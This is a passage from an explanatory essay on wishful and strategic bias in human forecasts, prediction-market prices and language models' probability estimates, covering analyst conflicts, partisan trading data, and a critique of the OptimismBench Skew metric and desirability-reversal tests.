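Duchin and Lee used a language model to find optimistic and pessimistic sentences in earnings calls, the meetings where executives discuss results with analysts. Executives who opposed the sitting president were more pessimistic about both their company and the economy. Analysts whose party differed from the executive's reacted more strongly to pessimism about the company and less strongly to pessimism about the economy. Analysts seem to have interpreted the same words differently because they had different views of how the economy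 was doing. This explanation doesn't require them to know the executive's politics or want the executive to fail.

This would explain the gap as a difference in belief, without assuming that analysts wanted the company to do well or badly, or had a strategic motive. It explains the change of chief executive less well, because the gap opened within three months. Companies usually hold one earnings call a quarter, so analysts had heard little from the new executive by then. Some may have already known the executive's politics, or judged the appointment itself.

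### Warm recommendations and cool forecasts

The older explanation for slanted analysis is that analysts and their employers profit from it. Research on conflicts of interest has concentrated on brokerages, which earn commissions when clients trade, on investment banks, which want companies' business, and on analysts' own careers. In its review of earlier work, *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes analysts who often recommend shares too highly to the public, which generates trades from small investors, while giving fund managers useful information in private. An analyst who was merely too hopeful would probably mislead the fund managers too.

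Private conversations rarely reach a training set, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) found a similar contradiction in analysts' published research. Some analysts issue a relatively high recommendation and a relatively low earnings forecast for the same company on the same day, as Li and Xing (2019) describe it in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*.

Suppose analysts on average expect a company to earn $2.00 a share and are neutral about buying its stock. One analyst says "buy" and forecasts $2.10, which could reflect hope, good information or a sales pitch. Another says "buy" but forecasts $1.90. Hope doesn't explain the second analyst's views well, because it should have raised the forecast as well as the recommendation. Incentives explain them easily, because the recommendation encourages small investors to trade and the low forecast gives the company's managers a target they can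 beat.

A single mismatch between an analyst's forecast and recommendation can be innocent, because the recommendation also depends on the share price. An analyst may expect a poor quarter and still think the share is cheap. Repeated mismatches are more suspicious, particularly if they occur mainly when the analyst's employer wants the company's business.

Discarding analysts' recommendations would not necessarily leave honest earnings forecasts, because both may be strategic. Li and Xing found that analysts who used the two-tongue strategy, pairing overly positive recommendations with overly negative forecasts, were less accurate in their forecasts for the companies concerned. The strategy nevertheless helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion. If both are strategic, a model trained on them would learn to be too positive in its advice and too negative in its earnings forecasts.

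### Forecasts meant to change a vote

A forecaster may also shade a number to influence the event itself. Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow (2024), in *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, studied forecasts made around Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They began with a model in which a forecaster knows how the economy would do under Leave and under Remain, and publishes a forecast for each. A voter takes both at face value. The forecaster's payoff is:

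- *μ* + *ρ* if Remain wins
- *μ* if Leave wins

Here *μ* is the forecaster's reputation, the probability the market gives to their being honest, and *ρ* is their benefit from a Remain victory. They could help Remain by exaggerating its merits or the harm from Leave. The second lie is safer, because if Remain wins, as most people expected, nobody learns how the economy would have done under Leave. It is also more effective, because voters were less sure what Leave would bring.

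In one numerical example, the forecaster tells the truth as long as *ρ* is no more than 1.9. Between 1.9 and 15.4 they lie only about Leave, and above 15.4 they lie about both. Since *μ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the forecaster starts lying only when the benefit is worth nearly twice as much as a perfect reputation.

To test the model, the researchers compared financial institutions, which stood to lose from Leave, with other forecasters. Financial institutions overestimated the damage to short-term growth by 0.73 percentage points more than the others did. The researchers found no evidence of a difference between the two groups' forecasts for Remain. Institutions that newspapers had quoted more often in the past overestimated the damage by a further 0.4 points.

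Wishful thinking about the economy would have had the opposite effect, leading a bank that feared Leave to play down the harm, just as the laboratory participants who faced a loss tended to overlook the threatening pattern. Committed Remain supporters might still have convinced themselves of the worst about Leave, or exposed banks might have used more pessimistic models in good faith, but neither possibility readily explains why the institutions with the largest audiences were the most wrong. Financial institutions also did not differ from other forecasters at the start of the 2008 financial crisis or after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

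The study's weak point is that the researchers had no individual forecasts for Leave from before the vote, so they used forecasts published a few days after it. Their model predicts that a forecaster who lied will keep the same forecast for a while to protect their reputation, and the average forecast was the same just before and just after the vote. The gap had almost vanished by the end of 2016. But a sincere pessimist would also have kept the forecast for a few days and revised it as the economic data came in. The link with newspaper coverage is therefore better evidence that forecasters were strategic than the timing.

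Official forecasts can be strategic too. Kay and colleagues review evidence that the International Monetary Fund is too optimistic about countries with large IMF loans outstanding. European governments' forecasts are also too optimistic, especially when the budget deficit is close to the European Union's limit of 3% of GDP. A government about to exceed that limit has a clear reason to publish better numbers, but no obvious reason to be more hopeful.

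### Forecasts about AI

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of responding staff at the AI company Anthropic, against 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff benefit if the company succeeds, they work with the most advanced models every day, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for such jobs. Each of these would raise the staff figure, and the survey can't separate their effects because all three apply to staff and mostly none apply to the public. The response options also differed slightly. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers, whereas staff could only skip a question. Even if the staff forecast proves right, that won't show why they made it. Surveying people before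 and after they join, or comparing staff who have the same access to models but different financial stakes, would reveal more.

### What to record about each source

Few people preparing a training set could trace political donations as Kay and colleagues did, and even they matched fewer than half of their original 233 forecasters. Much of the useful information is easier to find. Before using a source's forecasts, record:

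- The date of the forecast, and what data had come out by then. Old information can otherwise look like bias.
- What the author and employer gain if the forecast comes true, and separately what they gain if people believe it. A shareholder may gain from both. A broker can earn a commission even if the forecast is wrong.
- Who the forecast was for, and whether it carried the author's name.
- Anything else the author published on the same subject, especially a recommendation that doesn't fit the numbers.
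- For economic and political forecasts, who was in office and any allegiance the author has made public. If the allegiance is unknown, compare the source's errors before and after a change of government.
- Past signed errors, split by whether the outcome was good or bad for the source. Count the separate episodes as well as the forecasts. The 2023 analysis of economists used 6,375 forecasts, but they covered only seven presidents.

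## Checking crowd averages and market prices

Many forecasts that a model could train on already combine other people's forecasts. Forecasting websites publish the average or median of their members' probabilities, and a prediction market's price reflects the bets of everyone who has traded there. Combining forecasts removes some errors very efficiently, but it removes wishful thinking only under certain conditions.

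### What averaging removes

Suppose everyone in a crowd is 5 percentage points too hopeful about an event, and their forecasts also scatter at random with a standard deviation of 20 points. If *n* of them average their forecasts, the expected squared error, measured against the true probability, is:

5² + 20² ÷ *n*

That comes to 425 for one person, 65 for ten and 29 for a hundred. It never falls below 25, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared hope. The hundred-person average is much more accurate than a typical member's forecast, yet hope accounts for 25 of its 29. A model trained on thousands of such averages would pick up the hope more readily than the scatter, because only the hope shifts them in the same direction on every question.

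The formula assumes that people's random errors are independent. But people who read the same news share some of their mistakes. If every two people's errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the figure for a hundred people rises from 29 to about 69.

Opposing wishes can cancel out in a crowd's forecast, but only if they balance. If wanting an outcome adds 10 points to a forecast and dreading it subtracts 10, an evenly split crowd will be right on average. If 70% of the crowd want the outcome, the average will be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points too high. Even an evenly split crowd can be off if one side cares more. A median can do worse than a mean. If forecasts in the 70% crowd differ only because of these wishes, the median will be the hopeful majority's forecast, which is 10 points too high.

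Anyone running a survey can deal with this by asking forecasters which outcome they want, averaging each side separately and giving the two averages equal weight. This produces the right answer in the example, but it would fail if the two sides had different information or if one side's hopes were stronger. The method can't be used on archived forecasts if only the overall average was saved.

### Why a price is not a plain average

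People who bet more money have more influence on a market price. A price of 60 cents is compatible with a wide range of average beliefs, as Manski's warning implies, and the range depends on how traders bet. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, use a simple model in which people buy more contracts the further the price is from their own probability. The price then settles at the average belief, weighted by the money each person commits. If nine fans with $10 each put their team's chances at 70% and one indifferent trader with $910 puts them at 50%, the average belief is 68% but the price is about 52 cents.

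Wishful betting loses money, so we might expect the traders who bet the most to be less wishful. A fan who pays 60 cents for a contract worth 50 loses an average of 10 cents to the seller. A trader who cares only about profit will keep selling until the price falls to 50, and over many bets that trader gets richer and the fan gets poorer. In 1992 Forsythe and colleagues proposed a similar explanation, the *marginal-trader hypothesis*, for the accuracy of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange whose 1988 election market admitted only members of the University of Iowa. Under this hypothesis, most participants had the usual biases, but a small group of active and unbiased traders set the price. This requires at least one trader who knows better than the fans and has both the money and the permission to bet heavily against them.

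Weighting by money does not help when the biased trader is rich. In the autumn of 2024, one person reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* and found that a rich trader with a mistaken valuation moves the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's capital. Other traders eventually correct the price, but more slowly if it influences their own valuations. In the last month of the campaign, Trump's price averaged 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on its competitor Kalshi, but nobody has established how much of that gap the one trader caused.

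### When an unrepresentative crowd distorts the price

Critics of the 2024 election markets complained that the traders, mostly young men, were nothing like the electorate. Crane and Strumpf reply that an unrepresentative crowd is not enough. It distorts the price only if traders' beliefs also depend on who they are. To a first approximation:

price error ≈ *s* × *ρ* × *Δ*

*Δ* is the gap between the politics of traders, weighted by the money they stake, and the politics of voters. *ρ* is how strongly traders' own politics bias their estimates of the electorate, and *s* is how much each point of misjudged support changes the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the money comes from people 20 points less Republican than the country, and *ρ* is 0.1. The traders will then underestimate Republican support by 2 points. In a close race where a point of support is worth 5 points of probability,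 the Republican's price will be 10 points too low. If *ρ* is zero, the gap does not affect the price, however large it is.

The formula covers errors from other causes as well as wishful thinking. A Democrat might overrate the Democratic candidate out of hope, or because all the neighbours are voting for her. But it covers only errors that come from the make-up of the crowd. If people of every background err in the same direction, even a perfectly representative market will get the price wrong.

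### Who set the price on Kalshi

To test their account, Crane and Strumpf obtained anonymized records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, for the month before the 2024 presidential election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader lived in a postcode where Trump took 28% of the two-party vote, compared with 49% for the average resident. If the traders had backed the candidate their neighbours preferred, the price would have favoured Kamala Harris, but Trump was the favourite.

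The records don't give traders' parties, so Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's postcode. They counted a trader from a postcode that voted 80% for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then compared the share of their money that Republicans and Democrats, counted this way, put on Republican victories. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points.

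| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Harris | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 73% | 6.8 |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 44% | 6.9 |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 41% | 4.5 |
| Over 100 | 5% | 93% | 35% | −0.2 |

People who traded only once put 73% of their volume on Harris and lost 56 cents of every dollar. Among those with more than 100 trades, the link with local politics disappeared. This fits the marginal-trader hypothesis, which predicts bias among casual traders and none where most of the volume is. But the single-trade bets were not necessarily hopeful, since even the notional Republicans among these traders put 68% on the Democratic side. Harris contracts cost about 40 cents, so some buyers may simply have liked the larger payout.

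Most postcodes contain voters of both parties, so the method will understate any partisan gap, and the true gap in the last row may not be zero. Crane and Strumpf checked this using only postcodes that gave one party more than 75% of the vote. The gap there was 31 to 37 points among people with ten trades or fewer, and −2.5 among those with more than 100. That supports their conclusion, but there were only 441 heavy traders in the strongly Republican postcodes, and the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

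A more serious difficulty is that many heavy traders had no view on the election and bought both sides to profit from price movements. When Crane and Strumpf separated them out, the remaining heavy traders, who bet mostly one way, still had a partisan gap of 4.8 points, or about 20 points in the one-party postcodes. Crane and Strumpf respond that the two-sided traders supplied four-fifths of the heavy traders' money and paid fair prices on average. But someone who buys a contract on each side at the same moment pays about a dollar and gets a dollar back, whether or not the prices are fair. The price may therefore have largely reflected the opinions of the one-way traders.

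The 93% is also less decisive than it looks, because it counts all buying and selling, and heavy traders use the same money many times. Crane and Strumpf judge the direction of trades by purchases alone. People with more than 100 trades spent about 55% of the $169 million that went to buying positions on the two main presidential contracts. When Crane and Strumpf weighted all traders by their purchases and compared people who traded about equally often, those in postcodes 10 points more Republican still put about 3 points more of their money on Republicans.

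Kalshi supplied the data and has an obvious interest in the finding that its prices are unbiased. This isn't evidence of a mistake, but an independent team would need the same records to repeat the analysis. Kalshi's price may also have followed prices on other platforms. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, compared nine betting platforms to see where new information reached the price first, and attributed nearly 85% of this price discovery to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. Nobody has comparable data on who was trading on those two platforms.

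### What happens under a cap

By contrast, PredictIt, an American exchange, limited each person to $850 per contract, so profit-seekers couldn't bet enough to offset a candidate's supporters. Crane and Strumpf had the party registration of some of its 2016 traders. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36%. This 22-point gap is several times the largest in the Kalshi table, but smaller than the gap of more than 30 points between casual traders in Kalshi's one-party postcodes, which is the fairer comparison. Partisans may bet much the same way on both exchanges, with less money from disinterested traders on PredictIt to offset them. The sample included only 239 traders registered to a major party.

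Traders sometimes bet against the outcome they want. Other things equal, people who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more contracts on a Trump win, which Crane and Strumpf interpret as insurance against the result the donors feared. Such a hedge moves the price against the trader's preferred outcome even though the trader's beliefs haven't changed.

Whether the cap makes prices worse is unclear. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt had a worse Brier score on the national race than the uncapped markets, 0.219 compared with 0.166 to 0.185. But it did only slightly worse than Kalshi on the two battleground states and two Senate races that both listed. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang in which PredictIt did better, with 93% of its markets favouring the eventual winner, against 78% of Kalshi's. However, that measure treats a price of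 51 cents the same as one of 99, and the exchanges didn't list the same contests. Stershic and Gujral, in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, found PredictIt's contracts chronically mispriced compared with those of the Iowa markets. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because Iowa's limit is tighter, at $500 in total. PredictIt also charges a fee on profits, which makes small errors not worth correcting.

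### One election night and a longer record

Kalshi's prices beat every poll-based model in the national race, with a Brier score of 0.185 against 0.241 for the best of them. Most of that advantage comes from one event, Trump's win. A forecaster who gave Trump 60% every day would have scored 0.16, and one who gave him 50% would have scored 0.25. If Harris had won, the 60% forecast would have scored 0.36, worse than the 50% forecast. The state results add little evidence, because an error in the national polls affects all the close states at once, and Crane and Strumpf treat the battleground and Senate outcomes as largely the same event. A model also scored better than the markets in the 24 House districts that Kalshi listed, where traders had spent only $236,000 in total.

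They also cite Kalshi's markets on inflation and unemployment, which forecast official releases at least as well as a survey of economists. But Kay and colleagues found that American economists' forecasts differed by party for growth and, for most of the period studied, not for inflation or unemployment, so these markets are a weak test of whether money removes party bias.

Zitzewitz (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?*, studied a longer record, the returns on election bets between 1880 and 2025. If markets had consistently overpriced conservative candidates, betting on them would have lost money over time. According to Crane and Strumpf's summary, Zitzewitz found no evidence of overpricing on either the left or the right. This is the strongest reason to think that election prices have no lasting political lean. Prices could still lean left in one election and right in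 another, as might happen if different people came to dominate the trading. Without data on individual traders, the study also can't show why it found no overpricing.

Market prices can still be wrong in a single election. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that the 2020 presidential markets showed clear signs of irrationality and bias despite their many participants. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and concluded that market efficiency should not be taken for granted.

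### When the whole crowd leans the same way

Elections are a favourable case for markets because roughly half the public wants each result, so bettors' wishful thinking can cancel out. That is less likely when a student asks strangers to bet on whether she will finish her thesis, because hardly anyone hopes she will fail.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, that users had opened about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the outcomes happened, so the prices were 4.4 points too high on average. In markets about outside events, such as elections or sports, they were 0.9 points too high. The error in personal markets was largest, at 9.4 points, among those priced between 20% and 80%, where the result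 was in doubt.

Part of the difference arises because personal markets attract fewer traders and more often end at a middling price. Chen and colleagues still found a difference of 2.2 points after allowing for this and comparing markets at the same price, and 1.9 points when they compared personal and outside markets opened by the same people.

People can trade in markets on their own goals, but their trades do not explain the optimistic prices. Prices were just as optimistic in markets where the person with the goal had never traded, and the difference from markets on outside events was larger there, at 5.7 points. When the person did trade, they tended to correct the price, mostly near the end. Their orders supplied 38% of the total movement toward the true outcome, compared with 9% for people who opened markets on outside events.

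Prices on personal questions were too high from the start. Chen and colleagues say the overstatement arose with trading, which is true only relative to outside markets. Nearly all the markets opened at Manifold's default of 50%, which was about 5 points too high for personal questions and more than 7 too high for outside ones. Traders then removed most of the error from the outside markets and almost none from the personal ones. During the first day, they lowered outside prices by 4.5 points and prices on people's goals by only 0.8.

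One explanation is that traders are motivated by sympathy for the person and reluctant to bet against them. Another is that traders lack information. A stranger knows what the person intends but not how often they give up, and may take the stated goal as evidence that the person will achieve it.

The best evidence for sympathy comes from 294 markets on things the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness. These were not noticeably overpriced: prices were 0.5 points too high, with a range of uncertainty from 2.4 points too low to 3.4 too high. Traders had cut their prices by 6.4 points on the first day, so they could be realistic when realism was good news for the person. This resembles a desirability-reversal test, but the evidence available to traders changes along with the desirability of the outcome. Relapses and illnesses are rarer than achieved goals, so a trader with no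 sympathy would also have cut those prices. A question about falling ill also contains no stated intention that a stranger could mistake for evidence. Sympathy should make unwelcome outcomes underpriced, which the data neither establish nor rule out.

Comparing a person's acquaintances with strangers might have shown whether sympathy or ignorance causes the error. If sympathy does, acquaintances should be more hopeful and pick the winning side less often than strangers, and if ignorance does, they should pick it more often. Acquaintances did about the same as strangers, with an advantage of 0.4 points (range −1.2 to +2.0). Chen and colleagues count this in favour of the informational explanation, although they had earlier said that this explanation predicts better forecasts from closer contact. The result fits neither explanation particularly well. It would also appear if acquaintances both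 knew more and hoped more, and the two effects cancelled out. An "acquaintance" here was anyone who had traded or commented in another of the person's markets, which is a much weaker tie than friendship.

On balance, the evidence from unwanted outcomes slightly favors sympathy as an explanation, but the person's late corrections show that missing information also mattered. Because the markets use play money, some people may also buy "yes" in a friend's market to show support, not because they believe the outcome is likely. The main weakness of the prices was that they did not distinguish well between future successes and failures, so recalibrating them improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

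### Long shots

Bettors tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the *favourite-longshot bias*. The bias depends on an outcome's price rather than its appeal, so a disaster and a welcome event that are both priced at 5% should be overpriced by the same amount. When the unlikely outcome is a pleasant one, such as an outsider winning a race, the bias can be mistaken for wishful thinking.

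Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The result depends heavily on the counting method. Long shots lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract had equal weight regardless of volume, but gained 4.1 cents when contracts on the same event were grouped first. The bias appeared in politics and cryptocurrency markets but not in sports.

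These losses imply only small errors in the probabilities a model learns. A contract that costs 5 cents and loses 19.3% of its price is worth about 4 cents, so the error is about one percentage point. It would matter most to someone using the model to estimate rare events, because an estimate of 5% overstates a 4% risk by a quarter.

### Before training on a price

It is most useful to find out which outcomes a market's traders want. If they are divided, as in a national election, and can bet large sums, their hopes are unlikely to move the price much. But adding traders won't help if nearly all of them want the same outcome. This may apply to markets on a fan community's favourite game or a company's product launch, as well as to those on personal goals. As with any other source, it helps to compare signed errors on welcome and unwelcome outcomes. Comparing outcomes with similar prices keeps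 the overpricing of long shots from being mistaken for hope or fear.

For questions near 50%, the comparison needs about 400 independent outcomes to distinguish a lean of 5 points clearly from chance, and about 800 in each group to detect a 5-point difference between two groups. Copies of the same question on several exchanges add almost no information, because traders keep the prices close together.

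The record should include trading volume, especially for recent data. According to ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), 460 of the 470 congressional seats up for election in 2026 had a market, whereas in 2024 Polymarket covered 16% of races and Kalshi 9%. Newer archives will therefore contain many more small contests like the House districts where Kalshi did badly. But dropping all markets below a set volume could discard good prices. Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) found that easier trading did not reduce errors on the exchange TradeSports and sometimes increased them. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* points out that a market may have little trading because its price is already right.

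The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell is worth saving along with the trading volume. Free Systems reports that this gap is more than 20% of the midpoint for most political contracts. With a midpoint of 50 cents, buyers would be offering 45 or less and sellers asking 55 or more, so a target of exactly 50% would be falsely precise. Position caps and fees are also worth recording because they can keep traders from profitably correcting an error they see. The time of the price matters too. On Manifold, prices were more overoptimistic about personal goals than about outside events at the same price, and the difference was greatest a week before the market closed.

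## Testing whether a model favours desirable outcomes

Checking the human forecasts shows what a model could have learned, but not what it did learn, because training may weaken a bias or add a new one. Anyone who plans to rely on a model's forecasts therefore needs to test the model itself. One method asks separately about success and failure and checks whether the answers are consistent. Another is the desirability-reversal test, which keeps the evidence fixed and changes whether the outcome is good news. A third compares real forecasts with what happened. Each method produces a positive or negative number, but a positive number does not necessarily mean the model is optimistic.

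### Asking about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for a final exam or a clothing shop thinking of selling online. They asked 16 models for the probability of the good outcome and, in a separate request, for the probability that it would not happen. The models answered each question five to ten times. The two probabilities ought to add up to 100, and the benchmark's score, called *Skew*, is the amount by which they don't:

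Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The benchmark counts a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By that measure, fourteen models were optimistic, scoring from +4.2 to +16.6 (Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash). Two were pessimistic, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Each model's margin of error was about two or three points.

As a control, Cho and Koshiyama added 15 items that stated the probability outright, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure and scored zero, so the models can do the subtraction. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, Skew varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. Skew also changed in post-training, and adding a warning about optimism to the prompt removed only part of it.

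### What Skew measures

The formula is flawed because it treats P(success) and P(failure) in the same way. Swapping the good and bad outcomes therefore leaves the score unchanged, when a measure of optimism should change sign.

Cho and Koshiyama's opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism, though most people would call the forecast optimistic. The score is the same whether the true chance of success is 70%, which makes the model's estimate of failure 15 points too low, or 85%, which makes its estimate of success 15 points too low. A model that answers 80% and 20% when the true chances are 60% and 40% has a Skew of zero, even though both answers are too optimistic by 20 points.

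A little algebra shows what is going on. Let *p* be the true chance of success in per cent. Suppose the model adds *a* points to whatever event the question names, and *d* points to good outcomes while taking *d* from bad ones. Then:

- P(success) = *p* + *a* + *d*
- P(failure) = (100 − *p*) + *a* − *d*

Adding these and subtracting 100 cancels *d*, the preference for good outcomes, and leaves 2*a*, where *a* is a tendency to say yes. If the model raises the probabilities of good outcomes by more than it lowers those of bad ones, Skew does reflect some of the difference, but its sign can mislead. For example, a model that lowers the probability of every failure by ten points and leaves the probability of success unchanged is purely optimistic, yet its Skew is −10.

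Subtracting the answers works better. Adding 50 to half the difference between P(success) and P(failure) gives *p* + *d*, the chance of success that the two answers jointly imply. Cho and Koshiyama published the components for six models from an early set of five runs. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged 7.3 points above 50 for success and 5.8 above 50 for failure. The last column of the table is calculated from those components.

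| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet are almost 21 points apart on Skew, or about 10 points per answer, but only 3.5 points apart on the implied chance of success. Sonnet is supposedly pessimistic, yet its implied chance of success is slightly higher than that of Haiku or Gemini Pro, which the benchmark labels optimistic. Someone who asked only about failure would get a higher probability of failure from GPT-5.4-mini than from Sonnet.

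These implied chances can't show whether any model is too hopeful, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows *p*. They can still be used to compare models that answer the same scenarios, since *p* is the same for all of them. The comparisons here are only approximate, because Cho and Koshiyama dropped answers of exactly 50, which some models gave much more often than others, and because differences of two or three points could be chance.

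The paper acknowledges part of this. It describes Skew as a measure of internal consistency, to be read relative to other models and not as distance from the truth. It calls GPT-5.4-mini's pattern "compound overclaim" rather than directional optimism. Earlier work on paired questions reported only how far each pair of answers was from summing to 100. Keeping the sign also shows whether a model tends to claim too much or too little. This is useful because a planner who asks GPT-5.4-mini only about success will get a higher number than the model's answer about failure would justify. But the paper still calls fourteen models optimistic, and the algebra contradicts its claim that the paired design separates the bias from yes-saying.

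One of the robustness checks has the same weakness. To rule out flattery, Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend, and found an effect of less than two points. If that effect is a change in Skew, the check couldn't have detected flattery that raised the chance of success and lowered the chance of failure equally. Another check sent scenarios back for review when the sum of the two answers differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average across models. This is a reasonable way to catch lopsided wording, but it also removes the scenarios with the largest Skew.

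The sign of Skew reversed when the wording changed. In a smaller trial with seven models and ten scenarios, the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Six of the seven had negative scores, from −13.2 to −69.6. When they rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks, all seven had positive scores, from +16.2 to +42.3. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the same model can be cautious in one task and favour opportunity in another. But these scores also come from adding two ratings. Llama-3.3-70B's −69.6 means that its ratings for acting and not acting added up to only about 30, so it recommended neither strongly. Significance ratings need not add up to 100 either, since a venture can have large opportunities and large risks at once.

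It also isn't safe to guess whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts to classify and worded each question several ways. People tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, but in English these models leaned toward "no", even when "no" meant agreement. Turning a neutral choice into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Classifying legal texts isn't forecasting, but the result suggests measuring a model's lean each time.

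Anyone running paired questions should therefore report both answers as well as their sum. It also helps to include pairs about outcomes nobody cares about, such as whether a parcel's tracking number ends in an even digit or whether the next caller's surname has more than six letters. If the sums for these pairs miss 100 by as much as the sums for exams and startups do, the error is unrelated to whether the outcomes are good or bad.

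### Making the same event good or bad news

The desirability-reversal test measures exactly what Skew cancels. Suppose a prompt gives a week of rainfall figures and a river's current level, and asks for the probability that the river will pass three metres by Sunday. In one version that would refill a reservoir and end water rationing. In another it would flood the lower part of a town. A neutral version mentions no consequences. Since the event and the evidence are the same, the difference between the welcome and unwelcome versions is:

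(*p* + *a* + *d*) − (*p* + *a* − *d*) = 2*d*

Comparing a model's forecasts for desirable and undesirable versions of the same event cancels out both its tendency to say yes and the event's true probability, because these affect both forecasts equally. The test therefore works even for events whose outcomes are never known. Comparing each forecast with the one for a neutral version shows whether desirability raises the forecast or undesirability lowers it.

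Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. The models estimated the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn, of a hurricane hitting Florida, or of a team winning at American football or at quidditch, the game in the Harry Potter books. Each prompt stated a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, supposedly from a computer simulation. Some prompts only described the situation, while others told the model to imagine being in it or to answer as "Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida". The stakes ranged from very bad to very good, such as losing or winning $10,000 if the ball was blue. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

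Without role-play, the answers stayed at the stated 50%. A clear bias in both directions appeared in only two cases, both with the model playing Taylor. Sonnet 3.7 put a football team's chance of winning at 66.5% when Taylor was a devoted fan of that team and at 40.0% when Taylor was a fan of its opponent. For quidditch, DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33.0%. In some other combinations, estimates rose for a desired win but did not fall for an undesired result.

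DeepSeek's bias was uneven at the other stated probabilities. When the simulation gave the team a 25% chance, the model's answers were 40.0% as a supporter and 16.5% as an opponent. When it gave the team 75%, they were 82.5% and 26%. The last figure is suspiciously far below 75% and almost exactly the other team's 25% chance, so it may be an estimate for the wrong team.

None of the models was biased about the urn, so Yongsatianchot and Marsella tried harder to provoke them. They added six more models, including four built to reason at length. They told the models to let Taylor's emotions guide the answer and, in one version, that Taylor felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Three models then showed a clear bias around the stated 50%:

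| Model | Blue ball wins money | Blue ball loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 3 to feel hopeful also raised their estimates in a practice round with no money at stake. That round had no desirable outcome, so the increase can't have been a response to one. The models seem to have treated hopefulness as an instruction to give a higher number.

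### A wish in the prompt and a tilt in the model

A model prompted to play a devoted fan is following instructions when it overrates the fan's team, and an unbiased answer would be a worse performance. The overrating is evidence that the model can imitate motivated belief. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also reports that large models can accurately follow a rule of "motivated updating" when a prompt describes it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no assigned persona, and reports that the models do not appear to engage in motivated reasoning as people do.

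If a forecasting product starts every conversation by telling the model it is a passionate growth investor, the forecasts may be hopeful even if the model itself doesn't favour desirable outcomes. Rewriting the instruction would fix this. To test for the model's own bias, the prompt should ask for a forecast from no particular point of view, about an outcome that affects strangers. If the outcome affects the user instead, the test measures whether the model flatters.

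The lack of bias without role-play is only mildly reassuring, because the test was easy to pass. Every prompt contained the answer, so a model could just repeat the simulation's 50%, as the models in OptimismBench repeated the stated admission rates. Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast their result with Irwin's card experiment, but Irwin's students made yes-or-no predictions, and people who gave probabilities in games of chance also showed almost no bias. A fairer comparison would include the model's yes-or-no prediction of whether the ball will be blue, as well as its probability.

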